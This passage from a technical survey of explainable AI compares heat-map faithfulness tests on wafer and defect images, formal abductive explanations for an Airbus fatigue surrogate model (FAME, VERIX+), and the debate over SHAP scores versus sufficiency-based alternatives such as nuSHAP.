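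RISE does not use the network's internals, yet with 4,000 masks per wafer it outperformed every explainer that did. The hypothesis alone would not suggest this result. The scores below come from one training run per network and 198 wafers, so the first column differs slightly from the averages above. "Own explainer" means Rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other networks.

| Network | Own explainer, zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Own explainer, blur |
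|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

All four networks evidently relied on small sets of pixels that a good explainer could find but Grad-CAM had not. This supports the view that the gap in the first column comes from the explainers, not the networks. The results also limit the hypothesis, because a close match to the network's workings did not produce the best map. Jia and colleagues therefore describe native readout as a guide to compatibility, not a guarantee of the best result. Rollout still has the practical advantage of needing only one run of the network, whereas RISE needed 4,000.

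RISE probably also benefits because the deletion test sets pixels to zero, the same change RISE uses to rank them.

### Blur instead of zeros

Jia and colleagues also tested the same networks and heat maps with the removed pixels blurred instead (last column of the table). ViT-Tiny with Rollout fell from first place to third, and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM rose from third to first.

Blurring may leave a compact cluster of failed chips visible, in which case a heat map that located it exactly would get no credit. Zeros erase the cluster completely but leave holes in the middle of the wafer that no real wafer map contains. The researchers prefer zeros for these data. They report no random-order scores for blur, so it is unclear whether any of the blur results beat chance.

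The problem appears even in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model's output is 1.2 times the brightness of pixel A plus 0.4 times the brightness of pixel B. A has brightness 0.5 and B has brightness 1, so they contribute 0.6 and 0.4. Painting a pixel black lowers the output by 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the best map ranks A first. Painting it mid-grey, with brightness 0.5, changes nothing for A and lowers the output by 0.2 for B, so the best map ranks B first. Both rankings describe the model accurately, but they rely on different definitions of "removing" a pixel.

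In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues from the DEEL project proved a result of this kind for all models that add up weighted pixel values. RISE and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the filling is zeros, and plain gradient methods are among them when it is random noise. The researchers also ran more than 15 explanation methods on a network for everyday photographs, and the deletion ranking changed substantially with the filling.

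The insertion ranking was steadier, but they do not recommend relying on it. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike those the network had learned from, because the test begins with an almost empty picture. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a similar reason for preferring deletion and adds that deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones.

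Even a realistic filling can preserve the evidence a network uses. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, software that paints plausible scenery into the gaps will replace snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead generate a filling for each network, an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. This filling removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training images. Because each network gets a different filling, the method is better suited to comparing explainers on one network than to comparing networks.

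Perturbation tests are only one way to define faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several definitions that are not equivalent. One requires the feature scores to add up to the change in the output, and methods designed to satisfy that equation pass automatically. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the model, the explainer and the test, so no explanation method can rank best in general.

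### Photographs of carpets and metal nuts

Jia and colleagues tried the same procedure on MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 photographs of products and materials such as leather, carpet and metal nuts. The networks only had to separate good items from defective ones, and they started from weights trained on everyday photographs. The set includes outlines of the defects, so the researchers could also measure how much each heat map overlapped with the damage, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

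| Network | Own explainer, deletion | RISE, deletion | Own explainer, overlap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

On wafers, this time with zeros as the filling, the networks' own explainers ranked in nearly the reverse of the earlier order. RISE went from best to worst on three of the four networks, and finer masks did not generally help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the earlier training gave the networks very different internal features. Alternatively, RISE's masks, which blank out about half of each photograph, may themselves have looked like defects. Nearly every masked copy would then score as defective, and the map would be mostly noise. The researchers did not try other fillings for RISE.

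ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped best with the real defects but had the worst deletion score of the networks' own explainers. An inspector who chose maps by how well they matched the visible damage would have picked the ones that least reflected the network's decision.

These results are exploratory. They come from one training run per network, and ViT-Tiny was again the weakest classifier. The sample size is also unclear, because the preprint reports 200 defective test photographs but the split it describes would leave only about 189.

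Jia and colleagues recommend that a factory with one network to approve first decide what the heat map is for, then test it against random order, against RISE and with a second filling. The comparison with random order takes the least effort, and on the wafers it was enough to rule out the Grad-CAM maps of the two most accurate networks.

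## Logic-based explanations for an aircraft fatigue model at Airbus

Software that generates logic-based explanations proves that each one holds before returning it, so they do not need the kind of deletion test used on the wafer heat maps. Airbus researchers have tried this approach on a neural network that predicts stresses in an aircraft's structure, and much of their work has gone into making the proofs faster.

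### The fatigue model and its stability requirement

Maintenance programmes for aircraft structures are often based on the worst case and on the assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has flown in much the same way, so airlines may replace parts earlier than necessary. A programme for each aircraft would require data on the stresses caused by its own flights. Physical simulations can calculate these stresses but are too slow for routine use, so Airbus trained neural networks, known as surrogate models, to approximate their results.

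*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) describes networks that take 216 loads on the aircraft and predict 81 stresses in its structure. Each network has two hidden layers of 165 neurons. Each hidden neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was then developing for use.

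A small change in the loads should cause only a small change in the stresses. Ducoffe and colleagues turned this into a precise requirement, with limits informed by Airbus's structure experts. Each load may vary by up to 5 per cent of its value. In response, a predicted stress of 10 or less, on the model's normalised scale, may move by at most 1, and a larger stress by at most 5 per cent. The limit therefore drops just above 10, so a stress of 9 may move by 1 but a stress of 11 by only 0.55.

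The researchers checked the requirement on 1,000 representative sets of loads. A set fails if even one of the 81 stresses can leave its limits. A network trained for 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, failed on 448 sets. One trained for only two epochs failed on 442, so longer training had not made the predictions more stable. Ducoffe (2024) suggested in a later presentation, *Robustness Verification*, using explanations to reduce the number of inputs and outputs in the problem. The model's developers would benefit first, because they need to know which loads make a prediction unstable.

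### Abductive explanations and the deletion algorithm

Abductive explanations guarantee an output by holding a minimal set of inputs fixed. For the fatigue model, let x be the original loads, fᵢ(x) the i-th predicted stress and tᵢ the distance it may move. The perturbation domain D(x) contains every set of loads within 5 per cent of the original values. A set X of loads is sufficient if:

for every x′ in D(x): if x′ⱼ = xⱼ for all j in X, then |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ tᵢ for i = 1, …, 81

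A set of loads X is an abductive explanation if fixing their values is enough to guarantee the model's prediction, and removing any single load from X would break that guarantee. For a classifier, the guarantee is that the class stays the same. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines it this way, with a lower and an upper bound for each input. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, extended the definition to numerical outputs by allowing them to vary within a threshold.

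If a set of loads already meets the stability requirement, nothing needs to be held fixed, so the explanation is empty. Abductive explanations of the fatigue model are therefore informative only in the roughly 45 per cent of cases that fail.

A simple alarm shows how to find one. It sounds under this rule:

alarm = (temperature high AND pressure high) OR valve stuck

Suppose temperature and pressure are both high and the valve is working. Any input not held fixed may change to its other value. The only abductive explanation is {temperature, pressure}. With both held at "high", the alarm sounds whether or not the valve is working. If either could return to normal, the alarm could stop.

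The deletion algorithm starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If freeing an input could change the output, the algorithm fixes that input again. Otherwise the input stays free for the remaining steps.

| Step | Input to free | Inputs held fixed | Can the alarm stop? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | Pressure high, valve working | Yes, if temperature is normal | Fix temperature |
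| 2 | Pressure | Temperature high, valve working | Yes, if pressure is normal | Fix pressure |
| 3 | Valve | Temperature high, pressure high | No | Leave valve free |

One pass is enough because later steps only free more inputs, so a change that stopped the alarm at step 1 would still stop it at the end.

When there is more than one explanation, the order in which an algorithm tries the inputs can affect which one it returns. If the valve is stuck as well, {valve} and {temperature, pressure} each guarantee the alarm. An algorithm that tries the temperature first will free it, then free the pressure, and return {valve}. If it tries the valve first, it will return {temperature, pressure}. Both sets are minimal because neither contains an unnecessary input, although {valve} is smaller. An engineer who saw only {temperature, pressure} might cool the machine without realizing that the stuck valve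 would keep the alarm sounding.

### Why every step needs a proof

The alarm has eight possible combinations of inputs, so a person can check them all. Even if each of the 216 loads could take only the lowest or highest value in its range, there would be about 10⁶⁵ combinations. Airbus used to test stability by sampling points near the original loads, but this was slow and could easily miss a violation.

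Software can also search for a violation with an adversarial attack, which uses the network's gradients to find small input changes that push a stress towards its limit. If the attack succeeds, the input under test must stay fixed. If it fails, a violation may still exist, in which case freeing the input would make the guarantee false.

An exact solver can settle the question by treating the network as a system of equations and looking for permitted inputs that break the requirement. If it shows that none exist, the input being tested can be freed. This is difficult because each neuron follows one equation when its sum is positive and another when it is not. Even a single layer of 165 neurons has up to 2¹⁶⁵ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Many neurons cannot switch within a 5 per cent range, which rules out most of these patterns, but the solver may have to work through the rest.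 Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The deletion algorithm needs one such check for each of the 216 loads.

A check that needs less computation calculates bounds on the network's output. Bassan and colleagues give an example with three inputs whose original values are 0, 1 and 1. They hold the second and third fixed and let the first vary between 0 and 1, so a hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 outputs between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges forward through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Because these ranges do not overlap, the network predicts class 2 for every permitted value of the first input, and the other two inputs are sufficient to determine the prediction.

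Such bounds include every possible output, but they may also include impossible ones. If the two ranges had overlapped, the result would have been inconclusive.

Ducoffe and colleagues combined the three kinds of check in their stability test. For the network trained for two epochs, they found the 442 failures with attacks, used bounds to prove that 554 other sets of loads were stable, and needed the exact solver for only four. This took 17 seconds, compared with 267 for the exact solver alone. For the network trained for 500 epochs, they needed the exact solver for 23 cases, and the combined test took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 for the exact solver alone.

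### Freeing many inputs at once

Inputs that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together, so testing them all separately, in parallel, and freeing every one that passes would save time but could free too many. Suppose again that temperature and pressure are high and the valve is stuck. The temperature can be freed because the stuck valve keeps the alarm on, and the valve can be freed because high temperature and pressure keep the alarm on. If both are freed, the temperature could be normal and the valve working, and the alarm would stop.

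Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that inputs can safely be fixed in parallel. If freeing one more input already allows a violation, freeing others later cannot rule that violation out. Software can therefore run many attacks at once and fix every input for which an attack succeeds.

VERIX+, a 2024 method by Min Wu and colleagues, saves time by testing inputs in groups. It tries to free half of the remaining inputs with one check, and splits the group if the check fails. However, it relies on an exact solver, and the order in which it tests the inputs affects both the size of the explanation and how long it takes to find. A good order would start with the unimportant inputs, but engineers usually want the explanation to find out which inputs are unimportant.

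FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations) is a method by researchers from Airbus, IRT Saint Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It uses the bounds to calculate how much each input could contribute to a violation, whereas earlier methods used only the yes-or-no result of each check.

Suppose a network assigns an image to class c. For each rival class i, the software calculates a linear function that is never lower than the rival's lead:

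fᵢ(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ Wᵢ · x′ + wᵢ for every permitted x′

The rival can win only if its lead rises above zero. Let bᵢ be the value of the right-hand side for the original image. This is normally negative, and its distance from zero is a safety margin. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to the right-hand side by moving within its range. If the feature's weight is positive, the worst case is the top of the range, and if the weight is negative, it is the bottom. The batch certificate for a set A of features is:

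Φ(A) = maxᵢ (bᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ), with the sum over all j in A

If Φ(A) is zero or less, no other class can overtake class c, and the software can free all the features in A at once. The certificate avoids the mistake in the alarm example because the linear function holds for every permitted input, including those where all the features in A change together.

The software then looks for a large set that passes. Each rival class has a budget, which is the margin −bᵢ, and freeing a feature uses up part of every budget. Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate this with two rivals and three features:

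| Feature | Cost against rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost against rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME first picks feature 3, which has the smallest share in the last column. It then adds feature 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding feature 2 would raise the total against rival 1 to 12, which is over the budget, so feature 2 stays fixed for now, even though it could have been freed on its own. This quick rule does not always find the largest possible set. In tests on four networks, an exact optimiser freed at most about nine more features on average in the first round but took roughly 9 to 12 times as long.

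The bounds are loose if every feature may vary, because they must then cover combinations that FAME will never free. FAME therefore considers only images in which at most m features differ from the original, and frees no more than m of them. It tries different values of m, keeps the largest set it can free, recalculates the bounds and repeats. When no more groups pass, it tests the remaining features one at a time.

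The resulting explanation is sufficient for the real network because the linear function never underestimates a rival class's lead over the predicted class. But it may include unnecessary features that an exact solver could have removed. Researchers who want a minimal explanation can then run attacks and VERIX+, which will have fewer features left to examine.

The same approach could apply to the fatigue model if an upper and a lower limit on each stress replaced the rival classes.

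### Faster explanations for the fatigue model

In June 2025, Boumazouza, Ducoffe and colleagues presented preliminary results in *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks*, comparing the deletion algorithm using only an exact solver with a faster version that also used attacks, bounds and batch freeing. They tested both on the fatigue model and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

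| Average per explanation | Fatigue, exact solver | Fatigue, faster version | MNIST, exact solver | MNIST, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 min 48 s | 2.14 s | 3,877 s | 496 s |
| Size | 107 of 216 loads | 36 of 216 loads | 112 of 784 pixels | 111 of 784 pixels |
| Calls to exact solver | 216 | 4 | 784 | 134 |
| Inputs freed in one batch | none | 176 | none | 286 |

Explanations became more than 500 times faster for the fatigue model and about eight times faster for MNIST. A single batch freed about four fifths of the loads but only about a third of the pixels, so the exact solver had much more left to do on MNIST. A fatigue explanation took around two seconds, so an engineer could request one for a prediction and wait for it.

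The drop in size from 107 to 36 loads is harder to interpret. Faster checks should not change the size of an explanation if every check reaches a conclusion and the order of the inputs stays the same. On MNIST, adding attacks and bounds without batch freeing left the average at 111.85 pixels. On the fatigue model, the same step reduced it from 107 to 72 loads, and batch freeing then reduced it to 36. One possible reason is that the exact solver ran out of time on some checks, which left loads fixed unnecessarily. In that case, the original explanations were not minimal, and the comparison overstates the faster method's advantage in size. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain the change or state how many sets of loads the averages cover.

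The 2026 paper on FAME reports experiments only on image classifiers, not on the fatigue model, and mentions numerical predictions and local stability as possible extensions. The most relevant result for industry therefore still comes from a set of slides.

### FAME on digits, traffic signs and photographs

Boumazouza and colleagues used four networks from the earlier VERIX+ study for the published comparison with VERIX+. Two classify digits, and two classify the ten most common types of German traffic sign. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. They averaged the results over images whose predicted class could change within that range.

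| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

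FAME alone was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. It found smaller explanations on three of them but larger ones on the fully connected sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe the reduction in size as consistent. For that network, FAME's first round produced explanations with 243 features in about one second, but the later rounds produced explanations with 333. The paper does not discuss this increase.

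VERIX+ alone and the combined method are both designed to find truly minimal explanations, but their explanations for the first digit network average 280 and 224 features, respectively. As in the example of the alarm with a stuck valve, different search orders can lead to different minimal sets, and the sizes of those sets can differ greatly.

These networks are also very small. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, far fewer than the fatigue model has. The traffic-sign network classifies only 86 per cent of images correctly. The results show that FAME speeds up the search, but a network in an industrial inspection system may have millions of weights.

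The researchers also tried a larger network, ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects. VERIX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME finished on every photograph it processed, but its first round freed an average of only 5.5 of 1,024 pixels because the bounds were very loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per photograph on a powerful graphics processor.

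The paper gives an average of 241 freed pixels for the full method. The extra step should only free more pixels, so the two averages may cover different photographs. If 241 is correct, the explanation still contains about three quarters of the photograph. A developer could rely on the guarantee but would learn little about which part of it mattered.

Bassan and colleagues try to speed up the proofs by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave alike and calculate bounds on the error this introduces. An explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, though it may contain unnecessary features. The software then enlarges the network step by step, and the explanation shrinks towards a minimal one. An engineer can stop as soon as the explanation is small enough. The researchers also tested faster methods that choose features without a proof,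 but in most cases the chosen features did not guarantee the prediction.

### What the guarantee covers

A proof that the fatigue network is stable does not show that the stresses it predicts are correct. The network could underestimate a stress by 30 per cent for every permitted set of loads and still be stable. Engineers have to compare its predictions with simulations or measurements to find such an error.

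Conversely, a correct model may fail the stability requirement. Suppose a stress is the sum of two opposing loads, 500 and −400, giving 100, and the requirement allows the stress to move by 5. Changing the first load by 5 per cent moves the stress by 25, and changing the second by 5 per cent moves it by 20. Both loads must therefore stay fixed, even though the model has calculated the sum exactly. Some of the instability that Ducoffe and colleagues found may come from this kind of cancellation rather than a fault in the network. They conclude that Airbus should investigate whether looser limits would be feasible.

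The guarantee also depends on the chosen range. Suppose the alarm's rule counts temperatures above 100 °C and pressures above 10 bar as high, and the current readings are 120 °C and 10.3 bar. If temperature and pressure may vary by 5 per cent, the temperature cannot fall below 114 °C, so the explanation is {pressure}. If they may vary by 20 per cent, the temperature can fall to 96 °C, and the explanation becomes {temperature, pressure}. An engineer therefore needs to know the range to tell what an abductive explanation guarantees.

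Because each load can vary only within 5 per cent of its normalised value, a load with a value of zero cannot vary at all. The software can therefore always free such a load, even if a small force on that part of the aircraft would change the stresses considerably.

The range may also include combinations of loads that cannot occur together. A gust affects many parts of an aircraft at once, but the requirement allows each load to vary independently. This makes the proof stricter than necessary and can add loads to the explanation. Marques-Silva describes methods that infer which combinations of inputs are realistic and search only among those. This may make the explanations smaller, but the guarantee depends on the inferred rules being correct.

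Each proof covers one set of loads and the loads close to it. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,000 tests do not show how the network behaves across the whole range of flight conditions. A certifier would still need an argument about the cases between those tested. The checks are fast enough that an operator could run one for every prediction, but this would reveal an unstable prediction only after the network had made it.

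### What an engineer can do with 36 loads

A maintenance engineer who sees a high stress probably wants to know which loads caused it. The fatigue explanations instead identify which loads must stay fixed to keep all 81 stresses within their limits. Suppose a stress of 100 is the sum of two loads of 50. If both loads vary by up to 5 per cent, the stress changes by at most 5, which the requirement allows. Neither load has to stay fixed, so the abductive explanation is empty, even though the two loads account for the entire stress.

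A list of 36 loads is also long, and Marques-Silva notes that abductive explanations can be much larger than people can understand. Unlike Shapley values, the list does not rank the loads by importance. Several minimal sets may exist, so a load missing from this list could appear in another, equally valid one.

Engineers could shorten the list by explaining one stress at a time. The 36 loads keep all 81 stresses within their limits, so they are sufficient for any one stress, and the deletion algorithm can search them for a smaller set. Engineers could also accept a weaker guarantee by using the probabilistic explanations Marques-Silva describes, which can leave out more inputs because they allow a small chance that the output will change.

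Explanations that fix inputs at exact values are limited, because no one can measure or hold a load exactly. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, compares several more flexible kinds of explanation on a small network with three inputs between 0 and 4. For the inputs 1, 1 and 3, the abductive explanation is "input 1 equals 1 and input 3 equals 3". An explanation with ranges is "input 1 is between 1 and 4 and input 3 is between 3 and 4". Another, "inputs 1 and 3 add up to at least 4", shows that a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. For a structure under several loads, this kind of relationship may be closer to how an engineer thinks.

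Such explanations can be harder to read. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) calculated them for a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical values. An abductive explanation fixed about eight values on average. The more flexible explanations took 0.04 seconds to calculate but contained 51 conditions. Thorough simplification reduced one version to about four conditions but took 17 seconds. On a network with 15 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, the simplification did not finish within the two-hour limit for the dataset.

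Developers can make better use of a long list than maintenance engineers can. If the same few loads appear in the explanations of many unstable predictions, developers can check how the network handles those loads or collect more data about them. They can also work on the problematic outputs, which Ducoffe found were about 40 per cent of the 81 stresses. She reported that training with the bounds built in lowered the success rate of attacks by 5 to 10 per cent on five of these. The benefit for maintenance engineers remains untested. Boumazouza and colleagues judge explanations by their size and computing time, and report no trial in which an engineer used one to make a decision.

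## Shapley values for sensor tables, and the dispute over them

Abductive explanations list the readings in a sensor table without ranking them. The best-known way to rank them is to calculate Shapley values, usually with SHAP, a software tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a count of more than 34,000 citations of the SHAP paper by May 2025, though citations measure use in research rather than in factories. Létoffé and his co-authors argue that SHAP's scores can mislead, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many papers that rely on them.

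### How the scores are calculated

Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the players are the input features. A value function v assigns a number to every set S of features. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their present values and the others vary. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

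φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in the average output when feature i is revealed after those in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The alarm from the previous section sounds if temperature and pressure are both high or if the valve is stuck. Suppose again that temperature and pressure are high and the valve is working. The output is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it does not. If each input is equally likely to take either of its two values, the alarm sounds in five of the eight combinations, so the average output is 5/8. Revealing that the temperature is high raises the average to 6/8, and then revealing that the pressure is high raises it to 1. Three inputs can be revealed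 in six orders:

| Order | Temperature | Pressure | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, pressure, valve | 1/8 | 2/8 | 0 |
| Pressure, temperature, valve | 2/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Temperature, valve, pressure | 1/8 | 4/8 | −2/8 |
| Pressure, valve, temperature | 4/8 | 1/8 | −2/8 |
| Valve, temperature, pressure | 2/8 | 4/8 | −3/8 |
| Valve, pressure, temperature | 4/8 | 2/8 | −3/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **7/24** | **7/24** | **−5/24** |

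The three scores add up to 3/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 5/8. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) gives this as a general property of SHAP scores and adds that the scores have no causal meaning.

The valve's score is negative because a working valve makes the alarm less likely than it is on average. But the only abductive explanation, {temperature, pressure}, does not include the valve.

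### How KernelSHAP approximates them

An exact calculation needs the average output for every set of features. Twenty features have about a million sets, and two hundred sensor channels have about 10⁶⁰. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, therefore uses a sample of sets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum:

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over all features i in S

Here φ₀ is the average output with nothing revealed, and the scores must add up to the difference between the actual output and φ₀. A set of s features gets this weight in the fit:

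weight = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) )

C(n, s) is the number of different sets of s features that can be chosen from n. The weights are largest for sets that contain almost no features or almost all of them. With 20 features, a set of one feature has about 49,000 times the weight of a set of ten. If KernelSHAP used every set, these weights would make the fitted scores exactly equal to the Shapley values. When it uses only a sample of the sets, the scores are estimates.

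Even exact scores simplify the model, because a sum with one number per input cannot represent that high temperature matters more when pressure is high too. In the alarm example, the fitted sum for temperature alone is 5/8 + 7/24 = 11/12, but the true average is 3/4.

The software also has to fill in values for the features it hides. KernelSHAP copies these values from background rows, usually past data, and averages the model's outputs. With 2,000 feature sets and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 200,000 runs of the model. The copied values may create impossible combinations, such as a machine at full speed that draws no power.

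### The case against SHAP

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) compared Shapley values with abductive explanations. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of the output, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that an explanation should not rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and show that exact Shapley values can do this. Their objection therefore applies to SHAP even with unlimited computing time.

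One of their published counterexamples is a small decision tree with three features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 1 |
| 0 | any | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

In the case to explain, features 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 1 and 2, so the output is 1. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, changing the other two cannot alter the output. But feature 1, the only one that matters for this output, has a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant features 2 and 3 have Shapley values of 0.083 and −0.5.

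Feature 1's Shapley value is zero because its effects cancel out when averaged over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. With nothing revealed, the average output is 17/12, because the outputs of 4 and 7 raise it. Revealing feature 1 first lowers the average to 1. Revealing feature 3 first rules out the outputs of 4 and 7 and lowers the average to 1/2, and revealing feature 1 then raises it to 1.

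This example depends partly on the numbers chosen for the outputs. In the July 2026 talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) replaced 4 and 7 with 2 and 3. Feature 1 then had the largest score in absolute value, at 0.278, followed by feature 3 at −0.222. If the outputs are only labels for types of fault, their numbers are arbitrary and should not affect the explanation.

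A simple remedy is to record 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes, instead of averaging the labels. In this tree, feature 1 then scores 0.5 and the others score 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports the same correction for a tree with four features. Engineers already do something similar when they apply SHAP to a model's estimated probability of one fault rather than to the fault's number.

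Marques-Silva acknowledges that the remedy does not help with yes-or-no outputs such as the alarm. It does not help with numerical predictions either. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. The model predicts 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it predicts −0.5 if feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 if feature 2 is 1. Suppose both features are 1. The average prediction is 0.75 with nothing revealed, 1 with feature 1 revealed and 1.25 with feature 2 revealed. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its score is zero. Feature 2 gets 0.25, although it has no effect on the prediction while feature 1 is 1. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed models with no sudden jumps that have the same defect.

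### How common the problem is

Marques-Silva reports that in 61.72 per cent of the 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. The error is less frequent for single predictions, occurring in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about 10 per cent. The more serious error, in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant one has a score of zero, occurs in 5,728 combinations, or about 0.5 per cent.

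Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of answers, unlike anything a company would train on sensor data. The count shows that the counterexamples are not isolated, but it doesn't give an error rate for industrial models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that listing every function is not feasible beyond a few features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for every even number of features from four upwards, the more serious error occurs in at least one function. The proof extends the result to larger models but doesn't show how often the error occurs in them.

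### Corrected scores and nuSHAP

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, blames the value function that SHAP uses, not Shapley values themselves. He and his colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

The idea comes from measures of voting power. If the features are revealed in a random order, one of them will be the first to complete a sufficient set. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it does so. In the alarm example, whichever of temperature and pressure comes later completes the set, so each scores 1/2 and the valve scores 0. If the valve is also stuck, it scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/6 each. The scores thus rank the features in abductive explanations.

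*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents a prototype of this approach called nuSHAP. It draws random orders of the features and estimates each score to within 0.0015 with a probability of at least 98.5 per cent. Proving sufficiency thousands of times for a complex model would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample of inputs and outputs. It treats a set of features as sufficient if no row in the sample has the same values for them but a different output. The time per check grows in proportion to the number of rows times the number of features.

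Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the result is accurate for the sample but not necessarily for the model. Suppose a plant's records include a moment when pressure was high, temperature was normal and the alarm was silent, but none when temperature was high, pressure was normal and the valve was working. High temperature then looks sufficient by itself, so it scores 1 and pressure scores 0, although the alarm needs both. The stated precision of 0.0015 covers only the error from sampling orders, not this mistake.

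The researchers compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten public data tables and one set of handwritten digits, using five types of model. They explained 50 cases from each table and 20 digits. They measured agreement between the two methods' feature rankings with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gave most weight to the top three features. Two rankings with the same top five features in reverse order would score 0.42.

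| Data | Features | Mean overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Census incomes | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Spam e-mails | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| DNA sequences | 180 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The overlaps in the table ignore the signs of the SHAP scores, because nuSHAP scores are never negative. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. This fairly describes the results for the digits but not for the iris flowers. In the July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva went further and said that SHAP's results were of very poor quality. The experiment does not establish this, because it has no independent measure of which ranking is right. The two tools calculate different quantities, so some disagreement is expected even if both work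 perfectly.

nuSHAP may also have had too little data for the larger tables. It reused the samples that SHAP had drawn, which for the DNA sequences averaged about 2,800 rows with 180 features. In such a sparse sample, many sets of features will look sufficient only because no row contradicts them. None of the tests used industrial sensor data.

### A different question, and several possible answers

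Létoffé and colleagues quote the defence that researchers have used SHAP widely and made significant discoveries with it, and reply that popularity does not establish rigour. A better defence is that SHAP measures how far each value moved the output from its average, and was never meant to identify which features suffice for that output. A working valve makes this alarm less likely on average, so a negative score is correct by that measure.

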